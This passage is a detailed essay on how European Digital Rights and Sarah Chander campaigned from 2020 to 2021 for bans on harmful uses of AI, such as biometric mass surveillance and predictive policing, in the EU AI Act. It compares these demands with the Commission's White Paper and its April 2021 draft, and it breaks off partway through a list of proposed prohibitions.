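# Sarah Chander, EDRi and the call to ban harmful uses of AI in the EU AI Act

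## How the EU planned to regulate AI in 2020, and who asked for bans

The European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act, its general law on AI, in 2024. In 2020, when the law was still a plan, officials, companies and campaigners disagreed about what kind of law it should be. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to let companies and public authorities use AI for risky purposes if the systems met requirements on such things as data quality and human oversight. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, replied that some uses do harm that no such requirement can prevent, and that the law should ban them. Campaigners call such bans red lines. Sarah Chander, EDRi's senior policy adviser, said in EDRi's *Can the EU make AI "trustworthy"?* (2020) that the coming law "must determine the legal limits, impermissible uses or 'red-lines' for AI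 applications". EDRi called safeguards crucial but argued that they were not enough for some uses.

### The White Paper of February 2020

The European Commission published its plans on 19 February 2020 in a white paper, which sets out policy options before a law is drafted. The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* aims to promote the uptake of AI and to address the risks of certain uses. Much of it concerns investment. The Commission hoped to attract more than €20 billion a year to AI in the EU over the following decade, and it called it essential that public administrations, hospitals and transport services "rapidly begin to deploy" AI products. It presented regulation partly as a way to increase adoption, arguing that a lack of trust was holding AI back and that clear rules would give citizens confidence and companies legal certainty. A regulator that wants to increase adoption has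 some reason to prefer conditions to bans, since a system that meets the conditions can still be used. EDRi objected to the aim of promoting uptake as well as to the rules themselves.

The rules followed a risk-based approach, in which duties depend on how much risk a use of AI carries. The European Commission wanted to avoid a disproportionate burden, above all on small firms, and so it divided AI applications into high-risk ones and the rest. To count as high-risk, an application would normally have to meet two criteria at once:

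- The sector. The law would contain a complete list of sectors in which significant risks are likely. The Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, which could include asylum, border control, the courts and social security.
- The use. Within a listed sector, the particular use would also have to make significant risks likely, for example because it had legal effects for a person or could injure someone.

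Under these criteria, hospital appointment software would not face the new duties. Healthcare would be on the list of high-risk sectors, but a scheduling fault does not normally endanger anyone enough to justify legislation. The Commission also named uses that would count as high-risk in any sector. These included AI used in recruitment and in decisions that affect workers' rights, as well as remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database) and "other intrusive surveillance technologies".

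Developers of high-risk systems would have to train them on data broad and representative enough to avoid dangerous failures and unlawful discrimination. They would keep records of the data and methods so that an authority could trace a bad decision to its cause, and they would tell buyers what the system could do and how accurate it was likely to be. The system would have to be robust, and a human would have to oversee it. The form of oversight would depend on the use. An official might approve every refusal of a social security claim before it took effect, while a driverless car might need only a stop button. An assessment before the system went on the market would check much of this, possibly through tests, inspection or certification. All other AI would stay under existing law, such as the rules on data protection and equal treatment, and its makers could apply for a voluntary quality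 label.

The European Commission's scheme had no class of forbidden uses. The German Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels of regulation, from no rules for the most harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. The European Commission cited this proposal, but as a sign that member states were taking different approaches.

Reactions to the two classes varied. In *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the German think tank cep approved of the distinction because the consequences of AI differ by application and sector. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, the philosophers Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, who both sat on the Commission's own expert group on AI, found it far too coarse. They thought the assessment before sale was the strongest proposal, but pointed out that a successful application soon spreads from one sector to others and that its risks change over time. An application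 without a high-risk label could therefore enter the European market and cause harm later. Their objection concerns where to draw the line between strict and light duties, and accepting it doesn't require supporting any bans.

A draft of the Commission's White Paper that leaked in January 2020 suggested a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, according to MIT Technology Review, but the published text contained no moratorium. The draft was also stricter about which applications counted as high-risk. Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'* reported that an application needed to meet only one of two criteria. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) noted that various stakeholders voiced concern about the idea of a ban as soon as the draft leaked, but their objections did not necessarily cause the change. Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital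 policy at University College London, told MIT Technology Review that the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic, though he was still disappointed by the result.

Instead of proposing the moratorium, the European Commission relied on existing law. EU data protection law already forbids processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, except under specific conditions. The Commission concluded that AI could be used for remote biometric identification only where the use was "duly justified, proportionate and subject to adequate safeguards". It left a ban possible by announcing a "broad European debate" on which circumstances, "if any", might justify such use in public places.

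### When the Charter allows a limit on a right

The Commission's formula about justified and proportionate use comes from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects rights including privacy, personal data, non-discrimination, asylum and a fair trial. The Charter binds the EU institutions, and it binds member states when they apply EU law. A government may limit most of these rights, but only under the conditions in Article 52(1), which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights quotes in *Article 52*. A law must provide for the limit, and the limit must "respect the essence" of the right. The limit must also genuinely serve a general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others, and be necessary and proportionate to that purpose. *Scope of Charter*, on legalblog.ie, mentions one formulation of necessity, which is that the authority has chosen the least restrictive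 measure available.

Suppose a city's police connect every street camera to face recognition software to find people wanted for theft. A law authorises the system, and the police meet all the conditions in the White Paper. They use software trained on representative faces, log every search, and have an officer confirm each match before anyone makes an arrest. These precautions reduce false matches and make mistakes traceable. But the cameras still scan everyone who walks past, including many people who are not suspected of anything, and nearly all passers-by fall into that group. This would be true even if the software never made an error. The scanning is unnecessary if detectives could find the same thieves by ordinary means. Even if they could not, a court may hold that constantly identifying a whole population is disproportionate to the aim of catching thieves. The use would fail the test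 on either ground, and better data or closer oversight would not change that.

A search for an abducted child might pass, because police who search one railway station for one hour interfere with far fewer people for a much weightier reason. Anyone who prefers conditions to bans can therefore argue that the Charter requires a judgment on each case. With a ban, lawmakers make that judgment once, in advance, for a whole class of uses. People then don't have to discover and challenge a system that has already harmed them, but the ban also forbids the occasional use that a court would have allowed. Much of the later argument about exceptions is about how many such uses there are.

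Lawyers also disagree about what "essence" means, and Brkan discusses the two main theories in *The Concept of Essence of Fundamental Rights in the EU Legal Order*. According to the absolute theory, every right has a core that no public interest can outweigh, so a measure that reaches the core is unlawful without any weighing. According to the relative theory, the essence is part of the weighing, and a proportionate measure respects it. *Preserving the essence of fundamental rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter* defends the relative theory and warns that the absolute theory raises "high yet fragile hopes". The EU's Court of Justice gave the absolute theory some support in its 2015 *Schrems* judgment, which held that legislation giving authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Red lines are easiest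 to justify on the absolute theory, because safeguards cannot then make a measure that reaches the core lawful. But red lines do not depend on that theory, since the police in the example could lose on necessity or proportionality alone.

### How red lines disappeared from the 2019 guidelines

The idea of forbidding some uses of AI had already been raised, without success, in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission had appointed. The group's 52 members were asked to write ethics guidelines and then to recommend policy. They presented the guidelines, which are not binding, on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) state that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination.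 The White Paper later included several of these requirements as conditions for high-risk systems.

Thomas Metzinger, a professor of philosophy at Mainz, represented the European University Association in the group from 2018 to 2020. He described its work to the journalists Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining what nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, the automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Many industry representatives then pressed to remove the term "red lines". The final text contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable". It refers instead to "concerns" and "tensions" that a developer should weigh and document.

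Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from companies and their lobby associations, half the group, and four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave them a similar account. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, had secured the deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The story therefore comes from people who lost the argument, and the reasons of those who won are missing. Industry did not press for every cut. A passage on the long-term risks of very intelligent machines was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed.

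Metzinger's own article of April 2019 is both harsher and more generous than the interviews. In extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on their subject. He accused industry of "ethics washing", meaning that companies cultivate a debate about ethics to delay binding law. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who had worked with him on passages that the group did not adopt, shared his disappointment and made the same accusation in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Metzinger thought that only the next Commission, due to start work after the summer, could realistically draw convincing red lines. That Commission wrote the White Paper. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained that it published the paper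 without waiting for the group's final results, and that the members learned of it from the press.

Two years later, in Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), Metzinger still held that business representatives had stifled the more serious ethical proposals. He also granted that they had one good argument, that high standards in Europe may drive research, investors and good scientists to countries with low ones. This argument applies to demanding conditions as much as to bans.

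### Access Now, EDRi and Sarah Chander

After the expert group's red lines were removed, organisations outside the Commission's process took up the demand for bans. Early in 2020 the digital rights organisation Access Now published a short list of recommendations, *The design, development, and deployment of AI systems in the EU*. It asked for a moratorium, a suspension that lawmakers can later lift, on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It also asked for a ban on the mass scoring of citizens and on behavioural prediction such as AI lie detection and emotion recognition, which infers people's feelings from their faces, voices or other signals. Access Now gave two reasons, the "dubious scientific foundations" of these technologies and their potential for serious social harm. Better science would weaken only the first reason, because a lie detector that worked could still cause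 harm, and might cause more than one that did not.

By June, Access Now's position on surveillance had hardened, at least in tone. In a statement for EDRi's announcement that month, Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's Europe policy manager, said, "No safeguard or remedy would make indiscriminate biometric surveillance or predictive policing acceptable". Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

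EDRi, which published that announcement, is a network of organisations from across Europe that work on privacy, surveillance and freedom of expression online. It takes positions as a network, but its members, including Access Now, also campaign under their own names. Chander led its policy work on AI and non-discrimination. The biography printed with an interview by Chen, in *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center*, shows that her career began outside technology. She took a law degree at the University of Warwick and a master's in migration, mobility and development at SOAS in London, and worked on youth employment policy in the British civil service. She was also active in movements against immigration detention. She then worked on anti-discrimination law, racial profiling and police brutality at the European Network Against Racism, an advocacy organisation. Many of EDRi's proposed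 bans would also apply to policing and migration.

An EU law begins as a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide what changes they want and then negotiate a common text. The proposal becomes law when both approve that text. In February 2020, MIT Technology Review expected the Commission to start drafting at the end of the year. When EDRi answered the White Paper consultation on 4 June, it could therefore still hope to get its red lines into the first draft.

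## The bans EDRi proposed and its reasons, June 2020 to April 2021

On 4 June 2020 EDRi sent the Commission its answers to the White Paper consultation and a separate paper of its own proposals, *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Chander, 2020). Chander was the lead author, but the paper gives the position of the whole network, and 28 organisations took part in the consultation behind it.

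### Boundaries first, then safeguards

Chander argued that lawmakers should first decide which uses of AI anyone may develop or deploy, and for what purposes, and then set safeguards for those uses. A regulator who starts with data quality and human oversight assumes that the use is acceptable. In her view, the Commission had made clear proposals for safeguards but had not set adequate limits on which uses to allow.

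Setting limits in advance matters most where nobody can undo the harm. When EDRi announced the paper, it warned of "irreparable harms" that better training data and human oversight would not address. It did not define the term, but one example would be people avoiding a demonstration because the police were scanning faces there. A court cannot give those people back the chance to attend, though it can order a benefits office to pay money that it wrongly withheld.

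Chander also argued that laws built on individual rights miss many of the harms. Discrimination law protects people with listed characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin, but a credit scoring system may disadvantage people for their financial status, which the law may not list. Other systems disadvantage whole communities or districts. If forecasting software keeps sending patrols to one neighbourhood, residents who have never been stopped still live under heavier policing than people elsewhere, but they have no decision to challenge. Besides bans, Chander therefore wanted public human rights impact assessments for every lawful system, covering its effects on society as well as on individuals.

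She objected that the White Paper's list of high-risk sectors created loopholes, because developers find new uses for a system and move it from one sector to another while the list stays the same. She wanted regulators to look at a system's purpose and the harm it does. She rejected the Commission's division into high and low risk, but still asked for graded rules, based on "levels of harm". The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised other parts of the later draft in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), but they also thought that different rules for different levels of risk "make sense".

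Chander proposed three criteria for a lawful use of AI. The developer or authority must state a specific use and purpose. Scientific and policy evidence must support that purpose. In the public sector, parliaments, supervisory bodies and citizens must also oversee design, testing and deployment democratically, with citizens perhaps taking part through citizen boards. A city that wanted software to choose which restaurants to inspect would have to state that purpose, show that inspectors find more violations with the software than without it, and let the public examine the plan. Chander acknowledged that methods for such oversight needed more research.

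These criteria put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use AI. Chander, Jakubowska and Daniel Leufer of Access Now defended that shift in *Attention EU regulators* in October 2020. They asked how someone who skips a protest because of live facial recognition could ever "quantify" the lost freedom. They argued that companies and authorities should instead have to show, in an assessment others can contest, that a system respects human rights. They were responding to 14 member states, led by Denmark, which wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They also criticised a European Parliament report on AI ethics for drawing no red lines, though they granted that it left room for bans.

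Reversing the burden of proof is a weaker demand than a ban, because a company that supplies the proof may sell its product. EDRi's *Ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2020) points out that the EU would never allow an unproven drug or a dangerous toy onto the market. This comparison also falls short of an argument for a ban, because the EU allows a drug once its maker has shown that it works and is safe enough.

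### The seven bans

Chander asked the EU to forbid seven kinds of use, and described the list as open:

- Indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces. Cameras or other sensors capture the faces or other bodily features of everyone present, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything.
- AI that alone determines access to essential public services. Chander's examples are social security, policing and migration control. A program that stopped someone's benefits without an official's decision would fall under this ban.
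- Systems that claim to read emotion, mood, behaviour or sensitive traits, such as race or disability, in the delivery of essential services. This includes emotion recognition and some biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups from bodily features. A benefits office could not judge applicants' honesty by their voices, but the ban would not apply to an advertiser who did the same to customers.
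- Predictive policing, whether the forecast concerns a place or a person.
- AI at the border, and the testing of AI on marginalised groups such as undocumented migrants.
- Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and other systems that identify targets for lethal force, including for the police and immigration authorities.
- General scoring of citizens or residents. An authority combines information from many areas of life into one rating and treats people better or worse because of it.

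EDRi's announcement on the same day left out the bans on border AI and citizen scoring.

### SyRI and iBorderCtrl

Two European projects show what some of these bans would have changed. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined tax, benefits, housing and other records from several public bodies to flag people for fraud investigation. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The judges accepted that a state may use new technology against fraud, but held that this law did not fairly balance that aim with privacy.

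The SyRI ruling supports EDRi's complaints about secrecy more than its case for bans, since a more open system with stricter limits might have been lawful. The ban Chander proposed on AI as sole decision-maker would not have stopped SyRI, because it only flagged people, whom officials then investigated.

iBorderCtrl was a set of research projects for the Hungarian, Greek and Latvian borders, with money from the EU's research programme. In one of them, software analysed biometric data to predict whether people who wanted to enter the EU were lying. Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020), in *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, report that no real travellers took part in the Greek pilots and that the project ended in August 2019. They cite journalists at The Intercept who tried the lie detector and immediately got a false positive. One error reveals little about how often the software fails. Their better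 evidence is a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who found no scientific support for companies' claims to detect emotion from video. After public criticism the project team itself acknowledged that the technology could do harm.

The German politician Patrick Breyer sued for access to iBorderCtrl's documents, but no court ruled on whether its lie detector was lawful. Chander's evidence criterion alone would have kept the software out of use. Her bans would also block a lie detector that worked.

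### The detailed case against biometric mass surveillance

EDRi had worked out only one of the seven bans in detail, the ban on biometric mass surveillance, in a paper that Ella Jakubowska and Diego Naranjo published three weeks before Chander's. They counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with biometric technology in public spaces in ways that lead to mass surveillance, which they defined as monitoring that does not target a specific individual, whether the police, a school or a shop carries it out. The ban would not cover people unlocking their own phones with their faces. It would also not cover a police search for a particular suspect that does not scan the public, but the police would still have to show that the search was necessary, had a clear basis in law, and came with safeguards against abuse and data theft.

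Jakubowska and Naranjo base their legal argument on the *Schrems* judgment about access to the content of communications. They argue that indiscriminate biometric surveillance similarly exposes the political, artistic and social activities of whole populations, and so also reaches the essence of the right to private life. They treat this essence as absolute, so nobody needs to weigh the merits of a particular deployment. They write that the Commission should no more "risk-assess" such surveillance than it would genocide or torture.

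The comparison with *Schrems* is the weak step in the argument. As the paper mentions in a footnote, the Court had found in the earlier *Digital Rights Ireland* case that storing data about almost everyone's communications left the essence of privacy intact, because the data did not include the content. A record of who walked past a camera may be more like that data than like the content of a letter. The Court still struck down the data retention law as disproportionate, so biometric mass surveillance could well be unlawful on that ground. But a proportionality argument leaves more room for exceptions than an argument based on the essence of privacy.

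Jakubowska and Naranjo also argue that a perfectly accurate facial recognition system "can be even worse" than one that makes errors. Facial recognition makes more errors with people of colour, particularly women of colour, so it repeatedly misidentifies them. If engineers removed those errors, the police could track the same people more effectively without suspecting them of a crime.

### Different demands in January 2021

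In an open letter of 12 January, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), EDRi and 61 other organisations asked the Commission to put limits into its draft. The signatories included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Dutch jurists' association that had brought the SyRI case. The letter covers five areas, and its requests differ from Chander's list.

| Use of AI | June 2020 | January 2021 |
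|---|---|---|
| Biometric mass surveillance | Ban | Ban |
| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban |
| Borders and migration | Ban | "Ban or moratorium" until independent assessment |
| Benefits and other public services | Ban if AI alone decides | Legal restrictions |
| Scoring of people | Ban on general scoring | Legal restrictions, in the same area as benefits |
| Risk assessment in criminal justice | Not on the list | Legal limits |
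| Reading emotions and sensitive traits | Ban in essential services | A general concern, with no separate demand |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Ban | Absent |

The border demand is no longer strictly a red line, since a favourable assessment would end the moratorium. Even the position on predictive policing is less firm than it first appears. The signatories asked the Commission to prohibit it, but in their closing list they placed it under "legal restrictions or legislative red-lines" and used the words "explicit ban" only for biometrics.

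They did not explain these changes. A coalition of 62 organisations may find it harder to agree on a ban than one network does. The Commission had also excluded military AI from the White Paper, so the coming law was unlikely to ban AI weapons. But the letter also raises the surveillance of workers and the manipulation of behaviour, which Chander's list does not.

### Telling a red line from a high risk

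Chander's paper contains no rule for deciding which uses the law must forbid and which it may allow under strict conditions. She asks for bans on uses that are "incompatible with fundamental rights", but lawmakers need a way to identify them. Her list of proposed bans does not follow from her three criteria for a lawful use. A police force could state its purpose, prove that its crime forecasts are accurate and obtain parliament's approval, and she would still forbid the forecasts. The risk of irreparable harm does not explain the list either, since faulty diagnostic software can kill a patient and is not on it.

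Some of the bans also fit poorly with Chander's reasoning. The ban on AI as sole decision-maker no longer applies once an official makes the final decision, so in effect it requires human oversight, one of the Commission's safeguards. The ban on AI at the border depends on where a system is used, although Chander had criticised the Commission for judging AI by sector instead of purpose. Read literally, it covers software that predicts queues at passport control.

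Based on the argument about accuracy, a better rule might be to forbid any use that does serious harm even when the system works as intended. Biometric mass surveillance and general citizen scoring are strong candidates for a ban under this rule. So is predictive policing, if treating people as suspects because of forecasts about a group is wrong even when the forecasts are accurate. Benefit systems mostly do harm through errors and secrecy, which safeguards can reduce, so the milder demand of January 2021 seems right for them. Neither Chander nor the signatories of the letter stated such a rule, but Chander did not present her list as final. She wrote that "further research and democratic engagement" were necessary to determine the red lines.

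### From the MEPs' letter to the leaked draft

In March 2021, 116 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the Commission's leaders in support of the January letter. EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021) presented this as agreement that "we need AI red lines". The MEPs were more cautious, asking that the proposal include "the possibility to ban or prohibit" uses incompatible with fundamental rights. According to Digital Watch's *MEPs call on the European Commission to prioritise human rights*, they also wanted mandatory rules for some uses outside the high-risk class, to cover harm to groups as well as individuals.

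Commission President Ursula von der Leyen replied on 29 March. According to EDRi, she promised mandatory rules for all high-risk AI and "even stronger measures" for applications incompatible with fundamental rights. This was a concession, because the White Paper had no category above high-risk, though "stronger measures" did not necessarily mean bans.

On 1 April, 52 organisations including EDRi asked Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders for a ban on biometric mass surveillance "without exceptions". In *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), they argued that existing data protection law was not enough because public bodies and companies were relying on its exceptions, such as consent, and campaigners had to challenge one system after another. Campaigners had forced the Italian city of Como to shut down its system, but Turin then introduced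 the same use. This is good evidence that enforcement was weak, and it supports a clearer rule, but authorities that ignore the existing prohibition might ignore a new one too.

A Commission draft from January 2021 leaked in mid-April. Its Article 4 was the Commission's first list of prohibited practices to become public. The list covered AI that "manipulates human behaviour, opinions or decisions" to a person's detriment and AI that targets people's vulnerabilities, according to EPIC's *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021). It also covered social scoring and indiscriminate surveillance. Business Recorder's *EU wants to ban use of AI for surveillance* quotes the draft as forbidding surveillance "applied in a generalised manner to all persons without differentiation". Taken literally, that wording would forbid very little, since any camera network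 watches only the people in certain places.

Article 4 also let public authorities use the prohibited practices to safeguard public security, "subject to appropriate safeguards", as Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* reported. The police could therefore still use these practices under certain conditions, an approach EDRi had opposed since June 2020.

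EDRi and 14 of its members published their answer, *Civil society calls for stronger protections for fundamental rights* (2021), on 20 April, the day before the Commission presented its proposal. They welcomed the prohibitions but urged the Commission to remove broad exceptions. They wrote that the exception for public security undermined the principle of a prohibition and would legitimise or even encourage harmful practices. They also objected that Article 4 did not ban predictive policing, risk assessment in criminal justice, biometric mass surveillance, AI in migration control or the recognition of sensitive characteristics. EDRi warned that two other articles might even legalise biometric mass surveillance under conditions that governments could easily meet.

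Von der Leyen (2021) defended exceptions in a letter of 10 May to Breyer, by then an MEP. She told him that the leaked text did not reflect the Commission's final position. She agreed that unconditional biometric identification in public could make people feel constantly watched and deter them from assembling, but said the technology could also help to find missing children, prevent an imminent terrorist attack and assist visually impaired people. She favoured allowing the police a few narrow uses, limited in time and place and approved by a judge or an independent authority. She added that high-quality data and testing would help to prevent discrimination.

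EDRi objects to such exceptions because the authorities must install the system before they can use it even once. Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that states find further uses for surveillance equipment that already exists. They cite the bulk collection of communications data, which began as a way to find terrorists and was later used to investigate burglaries. The example makes the risk plausible, but it does not show that a judge's limits on a single search would fail. Von der Leyen gave no figures for how many missing children such searches would find.

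## EDRi's critique of the Commission's draft of April 2021

The Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The leaked version would have let public authorities use any of the prohibited practices for public security, but in the published text only one of the four bans had exceptions for the police. In EDRi's *EU’s new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states* (2021), an op-ed first published by Euronews, Chander wrote that the proposal took a stronger stance on fundamental rights than many had expected. She argued that by banning anything at all, the Commission had accepted that some uses of AI are too harmful to allow. But she called the bans "relatively feeble", and over the following months EDRi set out how little they would forbid.

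### The four prohibitions in Article 5

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) divides uses of AI into those with unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. Article 5 lists the unacceptable ones:

- Subliminal manipulation. Nobody may sell or use AI that influences people below the level of consciousness to distort their behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm to them or to someone else.
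- Exploiting vulnerability. Nobody may sell or use AI that distorts people's behaviour by exploiting weaknesses due to their age or disability, again if physical or psychological harm is likely.
- Social scoring by public authorities. An authority, or a company acting for it, may not rate people's trustworthiness over a period of time if the rating leads to certain kinds of bad treatment. The treatment must either occur in an area of life unrelated to the data or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.
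- Live remote biometric identification by the police. Officers may not compare the faces of people in streets, stations, shops and other publicly accessible places with a database as those people pass.

The ban on live identification had three exceptions. The police could use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, such as missing children, and to act against a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety. They could also use it to look for suspects in any offence on the list for the European Arrest Warrant, which EU countries use to hand suspects over to each other, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use in advance, but in urgent cases the police could request approval during or after the search. The exceptions would apply only in countries that wrote them into national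 law.

### Harm, vulnerability and scoring

EDRi's fullest response, *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), dates from 3 August. In it, EDRi calls the first two bans too narrow because they depend on physical or psychological harm, which people would struggle to demonstrate when they cannot see how a system works. Chander had made a similar point in her interview with Chen, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, saying that the wording in effect allowed people to exploit others' age or disability "as long as it doesn't cause physical or psychological harm". For example, a betting site's software might pick out customers with dementia and send them offers when they are most confused. If they lost only money, the site could argue that the ban didn't apply. The draft covered likely as well as actual harm, but this would not help customers whose loss was purely financial.

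The list of vulnerabilities in the second ban was also short, so the ban would not cover software that exploited people because of their ethnic origin or sexual orientation. EDRi wanted the list to include at least every characteristic on which the Charter prohibits discrimination.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, whose analysis EDRi cited, also doubted that the manipulation bans would have much effect. They pointed out that manipulation often does harm gradually, without any single event serious enough to meet the threshold. The Commission's examples seemed far-fetched to them, including an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe and a talking toy that encourages children to do dangerous things. The toy also appears in the European Parliament's summary of the draft, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). *AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis by the Dutch AI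 policy organisation ALLAI, similarly found that the ban would cover only "a very rare and narrow set of practices".

The European Commission had already argued that data protection, consumer and digital services law could deal with other manipulation of adults. That argument is reasonable for the betting site, because consumer law already forbids many unfair sales practices, but weaker for a public authority, which is not selling anything.

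EDRi objected that the ban on social scoring did not cover companies, such as online platforms that give customers worse service because of a score. It also objected to the words "trustworthiness" and "over a certain period of time", and to an explanatory passage that linked the ban to scores for general purposes. A system such as SyRI, which rated people only for the risk of welfare fraud, could therefore escape the ban. EDRi proposed deleting these limits and replacing "trustworthiness" with "risk".

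That change could forbid a great deal, including banks' ratings of the risk that borrowers will default and insurers' ratings of the risk that drivers will crash. These ratings would remain legal only if the ban still applied solely to scoring that led to unrelated or disproportionate treatment. EDRi criticised that condition too, arguing that reducing a person to a few measurable indicators is objectionable even without proof of bad treatment, but it did not clearly recommend removing the condition.

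### The exceptions for the police

When Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, presented the draft, she said, "There is no room for mass surveillance in our society". Chander answered in her op-ed that the exceptions left plenty of room for it. She told Chen that European counter-terrorism measures had often led the police to profile Muslims, and that the list of serious crimes ran from rape and murder to "swindling". EDRi noted that the list also included forging administrative documents and trafficking in endangered plants. The three-year threshold would exclude petty offences, but many countries have maximum sentences of more than three years for fraud and forgery.

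The Commission described the exceptions as narrow. EDRi replied that even a search for one missing child can't be targeted, because the cameras have to scan everyone.

EDRi had more specific complaints about how searches would be approved. A judge could approve one on "clear indications" from the police, who want to use the system. The judge also had to consider the harm that might follow if the police did not use it, which EDRi thought would push judges towards approval, though the draft also told them to weigh the consequences for everyone's rights. The exception for urgency is a more serious weakness, since each country would decide what counts as urgent and a later refusal cannot undo a scan. EDRi doubted that approval would restrain a government that already escapes supervision. It cited a case against Poland, then pending at the European Court of Human Rights, over the lack of effective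 control of surveillance there.

EDRi also mentioned a 2019 Dutch trial that ended in acquittal because a facial recognition match was not sufficient proof, and concluded that such matches cannot be relied on in court. Detectives could still treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence.

### Clearview AI and other uses outside the ban

EDRi's *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* uses Clearview AI to illustrate a gap in Article 5, which covered only live identification. Clearview, an American company, collected photographs of faces from websites and social media without asking the people in them. A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software searches the company's database for the same face. Article 5 did not cover these searches because they use pictures taken earlier. The draft also excluded online spaces from its definition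 of publicly accessible places, so EDRi feared that it would not stop companies from collecting the photographs either.

The same gap applied to ordinary camera footage. The police could not scan faces during a demonstration unless an exception applied, but they could save the recordings and identify the demonstrators the following week. The European Commission justified treating live and later identification differently by saying that they carried different risks, and it wrote that a minor delay would not be enough to avoid the ban. False matches are more worrying in a live search because it can lead to an immediate arrest, with little time to check for a mistake. But the deterrent effect on demonstrators is the same in both cases. EDRi argued that later searches can be more intrusive, since the police can combine recordings from many places and dates.

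Article 5's ban also did not cover biometric identification by companies or by public bodies that were not enforcing the law. EDRi's *EU’s AI law needs major changes to prevent discrimination and mass surveillance*, its first long analysis of the draft, gave schools, local governments, supermarkets and transport companies as examples. The Commission said it had left these uses out because data protection law already restricted them. EDRi answered, as in the April letter to Reynders, that public bodies and companies were exploiting that law's exceptions. The case of Clearview gives some support to both sides. Hamburg's data protection authority had found against the company under existing law but, according to the title of a report that EDRi cited, ordered only partial deletion of the data.

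The last gap concerned sale and export. The first three prohibitions covered both selling and using a system, but the fourth covered only use. A city could therefore buy and install live facial recognition, and the police would need only an approval to turn it on. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper that sets Italy's comments beside the draft, shows that Article 2 applied the law only to systems sold or used in the EU, or whose output was used there. A French company could develop a system that was illegal in France and sell it to a foreign government. EDRi said this contradicted the EU's own values. Allowing such exports is hard to defend if the use is banned because it violates human rights, since people outside the EU have those rights too.

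### The data protection authorities

EDRi's claim that existing law was insufficient gained support on 18 June 2021 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* on the draft, the two bodies called for a general ban on AI that recognises human features in publicly accessible places, "in any context". They also wanted to ban social scoring by companies as well as by authorities, and AI that sorts people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds of discrimination. They considered emotion recognition "highly undesirable" and wanted the law to forbid it.

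These authorities enforce the law on which the Commission was relying, so their opinion that additional bans were needed is stronger evidence than EDRi's. They also disputed the Commission's reasoning about proportionality. In a passage EDRi quotes, they point out that the police have data protection obligations to everyone they monitor in an open area, not only to suspects. But they did not share EDRi's view of the whole draft. The EDPB-EDPS opinion welcomes the risk-based approach, while EDRi thought the draft was designed at its core to increase the use of AI.

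In July, EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* presented the opinion as an endorsement of EDRi's arguments, and in August EDRi copied the authorities' wording into its own demands. That wording is very broad. It mentions fingerprints, voices and keystrokes, and, read literally, would stop a train passenger from unlocking her phone with her face, which EDRi's 2020 paper had expressly allowed.

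### Which bans to add, and who decides

EDRi asked for a complete ban on remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, including online ones, and for six further prohibitions:

- AI in policing and criminal justice that claims to predict future behaviour, including where crime will occur and whether a person will reoffend.
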